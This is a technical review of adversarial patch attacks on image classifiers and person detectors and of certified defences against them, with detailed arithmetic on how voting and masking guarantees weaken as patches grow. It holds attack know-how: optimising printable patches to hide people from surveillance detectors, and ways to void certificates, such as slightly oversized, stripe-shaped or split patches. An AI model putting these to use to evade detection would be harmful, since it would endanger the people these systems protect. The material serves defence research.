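# Adversarial patch defences against large patches and physical attacks

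## What adversarial patches are and how defences against them are judged

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker optimises to make a vision model err. The attacker can choose any pixel values for the patch, but it must stay within one region of the image. A vision model here means a neural network that takes in an image and returns either a label for it or a list of the objects in it. The attacker can print the pattern on paper, cardboard or cloth and carry it in front of a camera, without access to the camera or the computer behind it. That makes patches a practical worry for surveillance systems and driverless cars, and researchers have proposed many defences. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* that the developers of those defences gave too little attention to patch size.

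### How an attacker makes a patch

Many early attacks on vision models changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. A patch attacker works the other way round, leaving most of the image alone and changing one region without restraint. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, put this formally. Let x be the original image, and let r be a grid of the same size that holds 0 inside the patch region and 1 everywhere else. The attacker may submit any image of the form

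x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x″

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x″ is any image at all. The first term keeps the original outside the region, and the second fills the region with whatever the attacker likes. Usually the attacker also picks the position.

Since nothing limits the change inside the region, the size of the region does most of the work of limiting the attacker. A larger patch is also never a weaker one in this model. As Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, point out, an attacker who controls a square may alter only some of the pixels in it, so every smaller shape that fits inside the square comes for free. Accuracy against the best possible attack can therefore only fall or stay level as the patch grows, and the open matter is how fast it falls. (A printed patch cannot copy the background behind it, so for real objects this is a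 good guide and not a theorem.)

The attacker finds the pixel values by adapting the method used to train neural networks. Training calculates how the model's error depends on each of its weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, and repeatedly calculates how the error depends on each pixel of the patch and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used this method to make a printed sticker. They wanted one pattern that would work in any scene, so they optimised it over many photographs, each time with the patch in a random place, at a random scale and turned by a random angle. In symbols, they looked for the patch p that maximises

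E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A pastes p into image x at location l after transformation t, ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and E averages over images, locations and transformations. In their demonstration a model called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana", with 97% confidence. Once the sticker lay on the same table, the label was "toaster", with 99%.

A picture of a real toaster, pasted into test images in the same way, was far less effective than the patch. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model that must give a cluttered scene one label learns to pick out the most salient thing in it, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object, but they did not test this. The printed patch also had some effect on a phone app whose model they had not used in the optimisation, but only when it took up a significant fraction of the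 picture.

### Classifiers, detectors, and what an attack on a detector can aim at

The toaster sticker attacks an image classifier, a model that returns one label for the whole image. An object detector instead returns a list of proposed objects, each with a rectangle around it (the bounding box), a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system then drops every box whose score is below a threshold, which is typically around 0.5 according to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Detectors tend to propose several overlapping boxes for one object, so a final step keeps the best-scoring box and deletes the others. An attacker can target any of these stages. Researchers are still developing stronger attacks, and the patch that Yan and colleagues built targets the scores, the box positions and the deletion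 step together.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made the first printable patch that hides a person. The patch is a board about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body to evade YOLOv2, a fast and popular detector. They optimised it to lower the detector's highest score for the presence of any object, with added penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. When they pasted the patch into test photographs by software, YOLOv2 found 26.46% of the people it had found without it. With a patch of random noise, it found 87.14%, so most of the loss came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body. They tested the printed version on video and reported that it worked "quite well", but did not count detections. The patch also worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a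 detector of a different design.

A hiding attack makes a detector miss an object that is present, while an appearing attack makes it report an object, such as a stop sign, where there is none. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) uses this division for road signs, and notes that researchers had mostly tried both attacks on academic models and seldom on commercial vehicles. Because a genuine stop sign also makes a detector report a stop sign, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts a pattern as an appearing attack only if people do not take it for the sign. In that paper's user study, 21% of participants took the new pattern for a normal sign, while 68% recognised a stop sign in an older pattern that contained the word STOP.

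Researchers test defences mostly against hiding attacks that stop a detector from finding people. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences mainly on hidden pedestrians and covered appearing attacks only in a supplement.

### Threat models and the two kinds of defence

No defence holds against an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide these limits into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For patch attacks, the limits on capabilities are the size, shape, number and position of the patches. Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, as cryptographers have done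 since the nineteenth century.

A certified defence has a proof that, for certain images, no patch within the threat model can change the model's answer. Chiang and colleagues built the first one for patches, and most later designs classify many partly covered copies of the image and compare the results. The proof covers every possible content and position of the patch, so the defender doesn't have to test attacks one by one. It holds only for the patch size and number of patches that the designers assumed. The defence may still work against a larger patch, but this isn't guaranteed.

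A heuristic defence, which many papers call empirical, has no proof of robustness, and its designers judge it by the attacks they tried. Most heuristic defences look for some trait of known patches and then mask or dampen the regions that show it. They often need no assumption about patch size, but a good result may reflect a weak attack. Chiang and colleagues showed this on Local Gradient Smoothing, a defence that dampens parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Against an attack that ignored the smoothing, with a patch 42 pixels on a side (about 2% of the image by area), the defended classifier kept 78% accuracy. When they included the smoothing step in the optimisation, accuracy fell to 14%, even though the patches could sit only in the corners of the image.

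An adaptive attack is optimised against the model and its defence together, with full knowledge of both. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker must build it after the defenders have completely specified the defence, and must account for any later changes. Designing a good adaptive attack is hard. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around thirteen published defences against manipulated inputs, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. It would therefore be unwise to put much weight on a defence that has survived only its own designers' adaptive attack.

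In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the patch on one model or defence and uses it on another. The attacker needs no knowledge of the target, but the attack is often weaker than one optimised on the target, as with the person-hiding board against Faster R-CNN. Stopping transfer attacks is therefore much weaker evidence for a defence than stopping patches optimised against it.

### What the measures count

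Certified defences of classifiers are usually judged by certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the defended model classifies correctly and provably still would under any attack the threat model allows. Xiang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against one square patch that covers 2% of the image and may sit anywhere. Without any attack, the same model classified 83.9% of the images correctly. The difference, about 22% of all test images, consists of images that the model classifies correctly but the proof does not cover, though a successful patch may not exist for every one of them. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, while accuracy under the attacks that have been tried is an upper bound.

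Detectors need other measures, since a detector can be partly right. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, usually when the area the two boxes share is more than half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real people found. Both are measured repeatedly as the confidence threshold is lowered, which gives a curve of precision against recall. Average precision, or AP, is the area under this curve, from 0 to 100%, and a higher AP means that the defence did better.

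Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the attack succeeds, so a lower rate is better for the defence. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful when no "person" box with confidence above 0.5 sufficiently overlaps the true box.

These two measures can rank the same defences in opposite order. Suppose ten images each show one person wearing a patch, and neither defended detector reports any false boxes.

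| | Correct boxes | AP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | all ten images, each with confidence 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Defence B | six images, each with confidence 0.9 | 60% | 40% |

A ranks first by AP because it finds everyone at a low enough threshold. By ASR, it fails completely because all ten of its boxes fall below 0.5, and a camera system with its alarm set at that threshold would miss every person. False boxes can lower AP but have no effect on ASR.

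In a digital evaluation, software pastes or renders the patch into the image. In a physical one, somebody prints or wears the patch and a real camera films it. Zhang and colleagues report AP for their digital tests and ASR for their physical tests, so a defence's rank may change between the two because the metrics differ rather than because of the camera.

### What counts as a large patch

Papers state patch size in different ways, so the same patch can seem small or large. Much of the work on classifiers uses images of 224 × 224 pixels, for which the common sizes convert as follows.

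| Patch (pixels) | Side, as share of the image's side | Area, as share of the image's area |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 14% | 2% |
| 64 × 64 | 29% | 8% |
| 96 × 96 | 43% | 18% |
| 112 × 112 | 50% | 25% |

Xiang and colleagues describe the 112-pixel patch as half of the image size, but this is true only of its side length. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) say the 96-pixel patch covers about a quarter of the image's area, but it covers 18%. There is no agreed size at which a patch counts as large, but the standard tests of certified classifiers on ImageNet use squares covering 1% to 3% of the image, and Xiang and colleagues already call a 64 × 64 patch large.

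Patches used against person detectors scale with the person. Zhang and colleagues, following the 2019 work on hiding people, set the side of their baseline patch to 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. For a person 1.8 m tall in a box 0.6 m wide, the side is 38 cm, close to the size of the original cardboard patch, and the patch covers 13% of the box. The largest patch in their size experiment has sides one and a half times as long and covers 30%.

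A patch's share of a person's bounding box is not directly comparable with its share of the whole image. If the box is 150 pixels tall in a 416 × 416 pixel image, the baseline patch covers 13% of the box but 0.6% of the image. Adversarial clothes, a shirt and trousers printed all over with an adversarial texture, cover most of the body.

A good score against a patch that covers 2% of an image, or 13% of a person's bounding box, doesn't show whether the defences weaken against larger patches because of one shared weakness or for separate reasons. It also doesn't show whether any defence has withstood a physical attack designed to defeat it.

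## Why guarantees based on voting and masking weaken as patches grow

Certified defences are the easiest place to start looking for a cause. A proof has explicit conditions, so one can work out which of them a larger patch breaks, and at what size. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the leading certified defences fall into two families. In derandomised smoothing, small pieces of the image vote on the label. In pixel masking, the defender covers parts of the image and compares the answers. (The original certificate of Chiang and colleagues belongs to neither family. It tracks the range of values that each neuron could take, and its training is too expensive for large images.)

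### Voting on strips

Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to patches because nearly every feature they use depends on nearly the whole image. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, each local feature depends on a region of 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than a typical input image. In *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), this network misclassified 99.9% of ImageNet images when attacked with a patch covering 3% of the image's area. To guarantee a correct answer, a defence has to prevent the patch from affecting most of the information the classifier uses.

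*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that classifies an image from overlapping vertical strips, each b pixels wide. The classifier receives one strip at a time, with every pixel outside it replaced by a special "no data" value. It can vote for one label, vote for several, or abstain. The defender repeats this for every starting column. Strips that run off the right-hand edge continue at the left, so an image n pixels wide gives n strips. The defence outputs the label with the most votes.

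A patch can change a vote only if it shares at least one column with the strip. For a square patch of side p, these are the strips that start anywhere from b − 1 columns to the left of the patch up to the patch's own last column. Their number is

Δ = p + b − 1

Now suppose the leading label has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. In the worst case all Δ strips had voted for the leader and the attacker turns every one of them to the runner-up. The leader loses Δ votes and the runner-up gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. If

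v₁ − v₂ > 2Δ

then no patch of side p can change the winner, wherever it sits and whatever is printed on it.

This argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it is pessimistic, because a strip with one of its 19 columns under the patch counts as wholly lost, although the classifier would often still read it correctly. The formula also doesn't include the patch's height, so a band 32 pixels wide that runs from top to bottom (14% of the image's area) weakens the guarantee no more than a 32 × 32 square (2%).

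On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, Levine and Feizi reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% against a 5 × 5 patch, compared with 30.3% for the method of Chiang and colleagues. On ImageNet, they reached 13.9% against a 42 × 42 patch. Better networks have since raised these figures. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of vote with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small tiles, and certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 1% of the image, 41.0% at 2% and 37.0% at 3%. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy with no attack, was 70.3% in all three cases, because the votes are the same and only the lead required for certification changes.

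### The patch size that defeats a unanimous vote

That decline cannot stay gentle as patches grow. Zhou and colleagues used images 224 pixels wide and strips 19 pixels wide, so there are 224 votes and Δ = p + 18. The required lead grows as follows.

| Patch side p (pixels) | Share of image area | Votes within reach, Δ | Lead must exceed 2Δ | Votes the leader needs if one rival has all the others |
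|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5% | 34 | 68 | 147 of 224 |
| 32 | 2% | 50 | 100 | 163 of 224 |
| 64 | 8% | 82 | 164 | 195 of 224 |
| 93 | 17% | 111 | 222 | all 224 |
| 94 | 18% | 112 | 224 | impossible |
| 96 | 18% | 114 | 228 | impossible |

The largest possible lead is 224, when every strip votes for the same label. Certification therefore requires 2(p + 18) < 224, or p < 94. At 94 pixels the patch reaches exactly half the strips, and the attacker can force a tie of 112 votes each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label that comes first in the list, so an image of the first class could still be certified at 94. From 95 pixels on, no image can be certified, however good the classifier is.

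On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 images for which all 224 votes were correct, so any strip 19 pixels wide was enough for their classifier to name the object. Against a 96-pixel patch, the voting proof could not certify the top answer for any of these images, because the patch touches 114 strips, which can outvote the 110 it leaves untouched. It is possible to certify the weaker claim that the right label stays among the top two.

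A real 96-pixel patch could still fail to beat the defence. To succeed, the attacker would have to find one pattern that turns nearly all 114 strips to the same wrong label, including strips that show only a column or two of the patch. The proof no longer rules out such a pattern.

Narrower strips raise the limit only slightly. For strips of width b it lies at p = n/2 − b + 1, so even strips one pixel wide would fail once the patch is half as wide as the image. Narrow views also carry less information. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 192 × 192, using networks whose local features depend on square windows of 33, 17 or 9 pixels. Against a patch covering 0.4% of the image, the three networks had almost the same certified accuracy (61.0%, 63.8% and 62.4%). Against a patch covering 6.2%, the narrowest view did best, with 37.5% against 26.8%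 and 20.6% for the other two. But its accuracy on ordinary images without a patch was only 75.0%, compared with 87.9% for the widest view.

### Counting the votes more carefully

The 2Δ rule is wasteful for images on which the vote is split. It assumes that all the votes within the patch's reach were for the leader, though some may already have been wrong. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues give a small example with eleven votes in a row, where C is correct and W is wrong:

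C C W C C W C C W C C

Suppose a patch can reach any three neighbouring votes. The lead is 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than 2 × 3 = 6, so the simple rule gives no certificate. But any three neighbouring votes include one that is already wrong, so the attacker can change only two correct votes, and the right label still wins by 6 to 5.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, turn this into a general test. For each possible patch position, they check whether the leading class's lead among the votes the patch cannot reach is larger than the number of votes it can reach. Any image that passes the 2Δ rule also passes this test, which typically adds about 3 percentage points of certified accuracy for the same model. It adds nothing when the vote is unanimous, because the leading class then has n − Δ votes out of reach and needs more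 than Δ, which is the same condition as n > 2Δ.

PatchGuard aims to remove the patch's influence. Its network produces a grid of local features, each of which depends on a small window of the image and contributes evidence for each label. For every label, the defence finds the block of neighbouring features that contributes most, removes it, and adds up the rest. The block is as large as the area of the grid that a patch of the assumed size can affect.

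To see why this limits the attacker, take one wrong label. Let t be the evidence for it outside the patch's reach, e the evidence the attacker adds within reach, and e′ the evidence the defence removes. Since the defence always removes the heaviest block, e′ is at least as large as e, so the attacker cannot raise the label's final score, t + e − e′, above t. The attacker can still wipe out the evidence for the right label within reach, and the defence then lowers that label's score further by removing another block of genuine evidence. An image is certified if, for every patch position, the right label's evidence after both losses is still at least as great as t for every rival.

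This defence has the same limit on strips. A 96-pixel patch can eliminate 114 of the 224 correct votes, and the defence's own 114-strip mask can remove the other 110, leaving every label with a score of zero. When Zhou and colleagues ran PatchGuard on strips, its certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to zero at 96 pixels.

A grid of small windows fares better than strips because a strip runs the full height of the image, so a patch can touch it at any height, whereas a patch above or below a small window misses it. In the grid version of PatchGuard, the windows are 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, which gives 26 × 26 features. A 96-pixel patch reaches at most (96 + 17 − 1)/8 = 14 of them in each direction, or 196 of 676. This is 29% of the evidence, compared with 51% for the same patch on strips. With this grid, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues certified 50.7% of the images in ImageNette, an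 easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a patch size where voting on strips certifies nothing. The same arithmetic applies to the square blocks that Levine and Feizi tried as an alternative to strips. With blocks 19 pixels wide, a unanimous vote would survive patches of up to 140 pixels.

The 94-pixel limit is therefore specific to strips. In any voting defence, a patch must not reach half of the votes, and the shape of the pieces determines how large a patch can be before it does. Strips still worked better than blocks against the small patches in Levine and Feizi's experiments, because a full-height strip usually shows more of an object than a small block does.

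### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser, the masking defence of Xiang and colleagues, gives the classifier most of the image at once. The defender covers one square of the image with a blank mask, runs an ordinary classifier on the result, and repeats this with the mask in different positions until the whole image has been covered. The masks must be large enough and close enough together that at least one hides the entire patch, wherever it sits. With that mask applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier will probably label it correctly. However, the defender doesn't know which mask hides the patch.

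A second round of masks settles it:

1. If all the answers from the first round agree, the defence returns that label.
2. Otherwise the defence takes each answer that differs from the majority, keeps the mask that produced it in place, and adds every other mask on top, one at a time. If the label never changes, the defence returns it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, the defence returns the majority label.

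An image gets a certificate if the classifier labels the patch-free image correctly under every pair of masks, a condition Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. By default they use 36 masks, six along each axis, which makes 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself.

The proof covers each of the three exits. Suppose a clean image has two-mask correctness, an attacker adds a patch, and a mask M hides the patch completely. The answer under M is correct, so the first-round answers cannot all be the same wrong label, and the first exit is safe. For the second exit, suppose another mask has produced a wrong minority answer. Adding M on top of that mask hides the patch and changes the answer to the correct one, so the wrong answer fails the test in step 2. The third exit is dangerous only if the majority is wrong, but then the correct answer under M is a minority answer. Because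 M already hides the patch, no second mask can change that answer, and the defence returns it in step 2 before reaching step 3.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser achieves 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image area, compared with 41.0% for Zhou and colleagues' method of voting on strips. Both results use a vision transformer.

### How larger masks use up the image

Masks have to be larger than the patch, since there are too few of them to try every position. If n is the width of the image, p the side of the patch and k the number of masks along each axis, Xiang and colleagues set the distance s between neighbouring masks, and the side m of each mask, to

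s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image with k = 6, s is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and m is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The table gives the same calculation for larger patches, next to the certified accuracy that Xiang and colleagues report on ImageNet.

| Patch side p | Distance s | Mask side m | Area under one mask | Largest area under two masks | Certified accuracy |
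|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33 | 64 | 8% | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64 | 27 | 90 | 16% | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 | 19 | 130 | 34% | 65% | 20.5% |

(Two masks of 130 pixels cannot fit side by side in a 224-pixel image. They overlap by at least 36 × 36 pixels, so they hide 65% and not 67%.)

Voting on strips stops working abruptly beyond a certain patch size, but masking loses certified accuracy gradually. It declines because the classifier has to recognise the object from less of the picture as patches grow, and an image loses its certificate if the classifier fails on any one of the 666 mask pairs. For an image to be certified against a 112-pixel patch, the classifier must recognise it with up to two thirds of it blanked out, wherever the masks fall.

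Clean accuracy barely reflects this decline. It stays above 80% even when the masks are large enough for a 112-pixel patch. A few mistakes under masks seldom matter on a clean image, because the defence returns a wrong minority answer only if it survives every second mask. A user who tests the defended model only on clean images would therefore see little sign that the guarantee has shrunk to a fifth of them. Clean accuracy collapses only at extreme sizes. When Xiang and colleagues prepared the defence for a 192-pixel patch, each mask hid 77% of the image and clean accuracy was 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

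Using more masks can recover part of the lost accuracy, but it takes more computation. More masks can be placed closer together, which allows each one to be closer in size to the patch. For a 32-pixel patch, a set of four masks must each be 128 pixels wide, and certified accuracy was 44.3%. With 36 masks it rose to 62.2%, but the time per image rose from 79 to 672 milliseconds. The gain levels off because a mask can never be smaller than the patch. Against a 112-pixel patch, two masks of the minimum size still hide half of the image.

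Certified accuracy also depends on the number of masks, not just the area they hide. Each of the four 128-pixel masks hides nearly as much of the image as a 130-pixel mask in the last row of the table, yet certified accuracy was 44.3% rather than 20.5%. The main difference is that four masks form only ten pairs, so the classifier has far fewer chances to fail.

For small patches, the masking proof does not appear to underestimate accuracy under attack by much. Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with patches optimised on the undefended classifier. Under their stronger attack, which tried ten positions per image, the undefended classifier got no images right and PatchCleanser got 69.9% right. The certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%. Accuracy under the best possible attack must lie between those two figures. These were transfer attacks, so an adaptive attack might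 bring accuracy closer to the lower one.

### What no defence can recover

Part of the loss is unavoidable with any method. Suppose two images have different correct labels but differ only within a region that a patch could cover. An attacker can turn the first image into an exact copy of the second by filling that region with the second image's pixels. A defence that labels the second image correctly must then mislabel the attacked first image, because the two are identical.

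The same argument works when the two images differ in two separate patch-sized regions, A and B. One attacker takes the first image and copies region A from the second. Another takes the second image and copies region B from the first. Both now have the same picture, with A from the second image and B from the first, and the defence can give it only one label. To guarantee the right label, the image must therefore remain recognisable with two patch-sized holes in it, not just one. This is why PatchCleanser uses a second mask. The voting rule has a factor of two for the same reason, since the attacker can both remove evidence for the true label and add evidence for another. Any further losses come from the particular method, for example from masks wider than the patch or from strips that count as lost when the patch touches one column.

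Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, against a patch that covers 2.4% of the image. With normal training, the smaller of the two networks had an error rate of about 3% when a mask was near the edge of the image, but 50% to 59% for each of the four masks over the centre. Certified accuracy was 1.7% for that network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test could be certified with the smaller network.

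Despite the occlusion limit, Saxena and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0% by retraining both networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. They didn't change the masks or the proof, so the masks had already left enough of most signs visible, but the networks had not learned to use it. They tested 2,000 images and trained each network once, so the exact figures may shift. Xiang and colleagues saw the same effect on photographs of house numbers, where training on partly covered images raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 41.6% to 53.0% for a ResNet and from 59.4% to 62.1% for the vision transformer.

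The road-sign experiment also shows that a masking defence can reduce accuracy if its classifier was not trained on masked images. Against patches optimised on the undefended network, the normally trained ResNet-50 classified 76.6% of the signs correctly without PatchCleanser and 74.6% with it. After retraining, the defended network classified 85.7% correctly.

Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues illustrate the occlusion limit with five ImageNette photographs, which show a French horn, a tench (a fish), a golf ball, a chain saw and a parachute. In each, a blank block of 96 × 96 pixels hides the whole object, and they remark that classification becomes almost impossible. A defence should not be blamed for failing on such images. Xiang and colleagues likewise show ImageNet objects small enough for a 32-pixel square to hide, and certified accuracy is generally higher for images with larger objects.

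Occlusion explains very little of the decline when a person can still see what the object is, because the visible part rules out the wrong label and a good enough method could use it. The clearest case is the 2,365 ImageNet images with unanimous votes. Any one of the strips that a 96-pixel patch leaves untouched is enough to identify the object, yet the voting proof certifies none of these images, and that failure comes entirely from the voting rule. PatchGuard's results on ImageNette also suggest that occlusion is not the main cause, since its proof covers 50.7% of the images at the patch size used in the illustration, though with only ten classes the background may sometimes be enough. Occlusion explains even less when people carry a patch, because one that covers 30% of a person's bounding box leaves the head and legs in view, and an unaltered picture of an empty street would not contain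 them.

However, naming the object in one attacked photograph, as a person does, is easier than certifying a prediction. The photograph has one patch in one place, usually a garish pattern that is plainly not part of the scene. A certificate must hold for every position, including directly on top of the object, and for every content, including a realistic picture of something else, so some of the drop to 20.5% at 112 pixels is surely unavoidable. Estimating how much would require knowing how many ImageNet pictures people can still name with two holes of that size in the worst places.

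### When the real patch is not the one assumed

The patch size that a certificate assumes is hard to choose in practice because it is defined in pixels, while a printed patch has a fixed physical size. An attacker can make the same patch cover more pixels by walking towards the camera.

A patch one pixel wider than expected is enough to void PatchCleanser's proof. With masks for a 32-pixel patch, one mask covers columns 0 to 63 and the next covers columns 33 to 96. A 33-pixel patch on columns 32 to 64 extends one pixel past the first mask on the right and one pixel past the second on the left. No other mask covers the whole patch either, and the proof requires one that does. Only 4 of the 192 possible starting columns cause this failure, but the attacker can choose one of them. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels, likewise needs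 an upper estimate of the patch size in advance.

PatchGuard has the same dependence, because the block it removes has a fixed size. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls PatchGuard's guarantee "brittle" because it offers no certified robustness against patches even slightly larger than the assumed one. This is because PatchGuard by default puts no upper limit on the evidence that one feature can contribute, so a single corrupted feature outside the removed block could in principle outweigh all the others.

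Underestimating the patch size is easier to correct with plain voting, because the defender uses the size only after the vote, when comparing the lead with 2Δ. The defender can therefore calculate the largest patch that each labelled test image withstands. With 224 strips 19 pixels wide, a lead of 150 votes is enough for any patch up to 56 pixels. A defender who guessed too low can leave the system unchanged and recalculate how many images the guarantee still covers.

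Defenders who use masks can protect themselves by overestimating the patch size. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues found that this reduced certified accuracy only slightly on ImageNette. When PatchGuard was set for a patch covering 4.5% of the image and the actual patch covered 1%, certified accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 89.0% when it was set for the exact size. The loss is larger on ImageNet. PatchCleanser with masks for a 64-pixel patch has a certified accuracy of 46.1% even when the actual patch is only 32 pixels wide, because the classifier must still classify images covered by the same large masks.

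A patch's shape affects these guarantees as well as its area. A stripe 2 pixels high that crosses the full width of the image covers only 0.9% of it, but no 64-pixel square mask can cover the stripe. In a vote on vertical strips, the stripe touches all 224 strips, so no prediction can be certified. If it were turned upright, it would touch 20. Xiang and colleagues showed that PatchCleanser can handle every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image area if it uses masks of six different shapes. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy against these patches was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be square.

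Splitting the patch in two also helps the attacker. The defender must then place masks in pairs, and an image can be certified only if the prediction is correct under every combination of four masks. On the same number of ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 45.8% against two squares each covering 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one square covering 2%. Splitting weakens a vote on strips even more. Two 32-pixel patches placed far enough apart can change 100 votes, so the lead must exceed 200 out of 224. Three can change 150, which makes it impossible to certify any image, though together they cover only 6% of it.

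## Weaker guarantees that reach larger patches

The certificates described so far guarantee that the defended classifier returns the right label whatever the attacker prints. This limits the size of patch they can cover. In a vote, the patch must reach fewer than half of the strips, and with masks the image must stay recognisable with two large holes in it. Several defences cover larger patches by guaranteeing less. Some guarantee only that the right label appears in a short list, and others may raise an alarm instead of returning a label.

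### A place in the top k

Zhou and colleagues designed the CostCert defence for systems that show several answers at once, such as a shopping app that matches a photograph to products. CostCert uses the usual vote over vertical strips but certifies that the right label stays among the k labels with the most votes.

Earlier proofs for such lists compared the right label with one rival at a time, and each time assumed that the rival receives every vote the patch could change. With 1,000 classes, these assumptions together give the attacker 999Δ votes, although a patch that touches Δ strips can redirect only Δ votes in total.

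Suppose 17 strips vote, 9 for panda, 4 for dog and 4 for cat, and a patch can reach 3 of them. If all three were panda votes, panda keeps 6, and the attacker could raise either dog or cat to 7. When the rivals are checked one at a time, both might overtake panda, so it seems that panda could fall to third place. But the attacker cannot raise both far enough, because dog and cat each need 2 more votes to draw level with panda and the patch controls only 3. Panda therefore stays in the top two.

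In general, let a be the number of votes for the right label that the patch cannot reach, and let b₁ to b_k be the same count for its k strongest rivals. To push the right label out of the top k, the attacker must raise all k rivals to at least a. The image gets a certificate if, for every patch position,

(a − b₁) + (a − b₂) + … + (a − b_k) > Δ

where a rival that already has a or more votes counts as zero.

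The old voting limit still applies for k = 1. When the vote is unanimous, a 96-pixel patch controls 114 votes and leaves the right label with 110. The attacker has enough votes to raise one rival to 110, but raising two would take 220. CostCert therefore certifies the 2,365 ImageNet images with unanimous votes for k = 2 but not for k = 1. By the same formula, a unanimous vote withstands patches of up to 93 pixels for k = 1, 131 pixels for k = 2 and 168 pixels for k = 5.

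At 96 pixels, where PatchGuard's certified accuracy is zero, CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images across three datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and German road signs), each with k = 5 and k = 10. The 57.3% must be for k = 10, because a place in the top ten is never harder to certify than a place in the top five. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 41.0% for k = 1, 52.8% for k = 2 and 66.4% for k = 5. The k = 1 figure is exactly what the older proof gives for the same vote.

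The guarantee for a single photograph weakens as the patch grows. For one picture of a marmot, CostCert could guarantee that the right label stays first against a 16-pixel patch, in the top four against a 48-pixel patch, and in the top eleven against an 80-pixel patch. A list of labels is still useful in product search, where a shopper can scroll through eleven results, but a car cannot act on a list of five speed limits. For a camera that decides only between "person" and "no person", a top-two guarantee is useless because it covers every possible answer.

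### An alarm in place of a label

Certified detection guarantees that every attacked version of a certified image either gets the right label or triggers an alarm, but not that the label is always right. "Detection" here means noticing an attack, not finding objects in a scene.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) masks one region of the image at a time, as in PatchCleanser's first round, and at least one of these masks covers the whole patch. If any masked copy gets a different label from the full image, the system raises an alarm. It certifies an image if the classifier labels it correctly in full and under each mask alone.

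The guarantee holds because the classifier gives the right label under the mask that hides the patch, as it did for the clean image. If the full image gets a wrong label, the two labels disagree and the alarm goes off.

PatchCleanser needs a second mask because it has to label even an image that two attackers could have made from different originals. A defence that can raise an alarm instead needs only one mask, because an alarm is an acceptable response to either attacker. With masks sized for a 112-pixel patch, its classifier has to be correct with 34% of the image hidden rather than 65%, and on 36 masked copies rather than 666.

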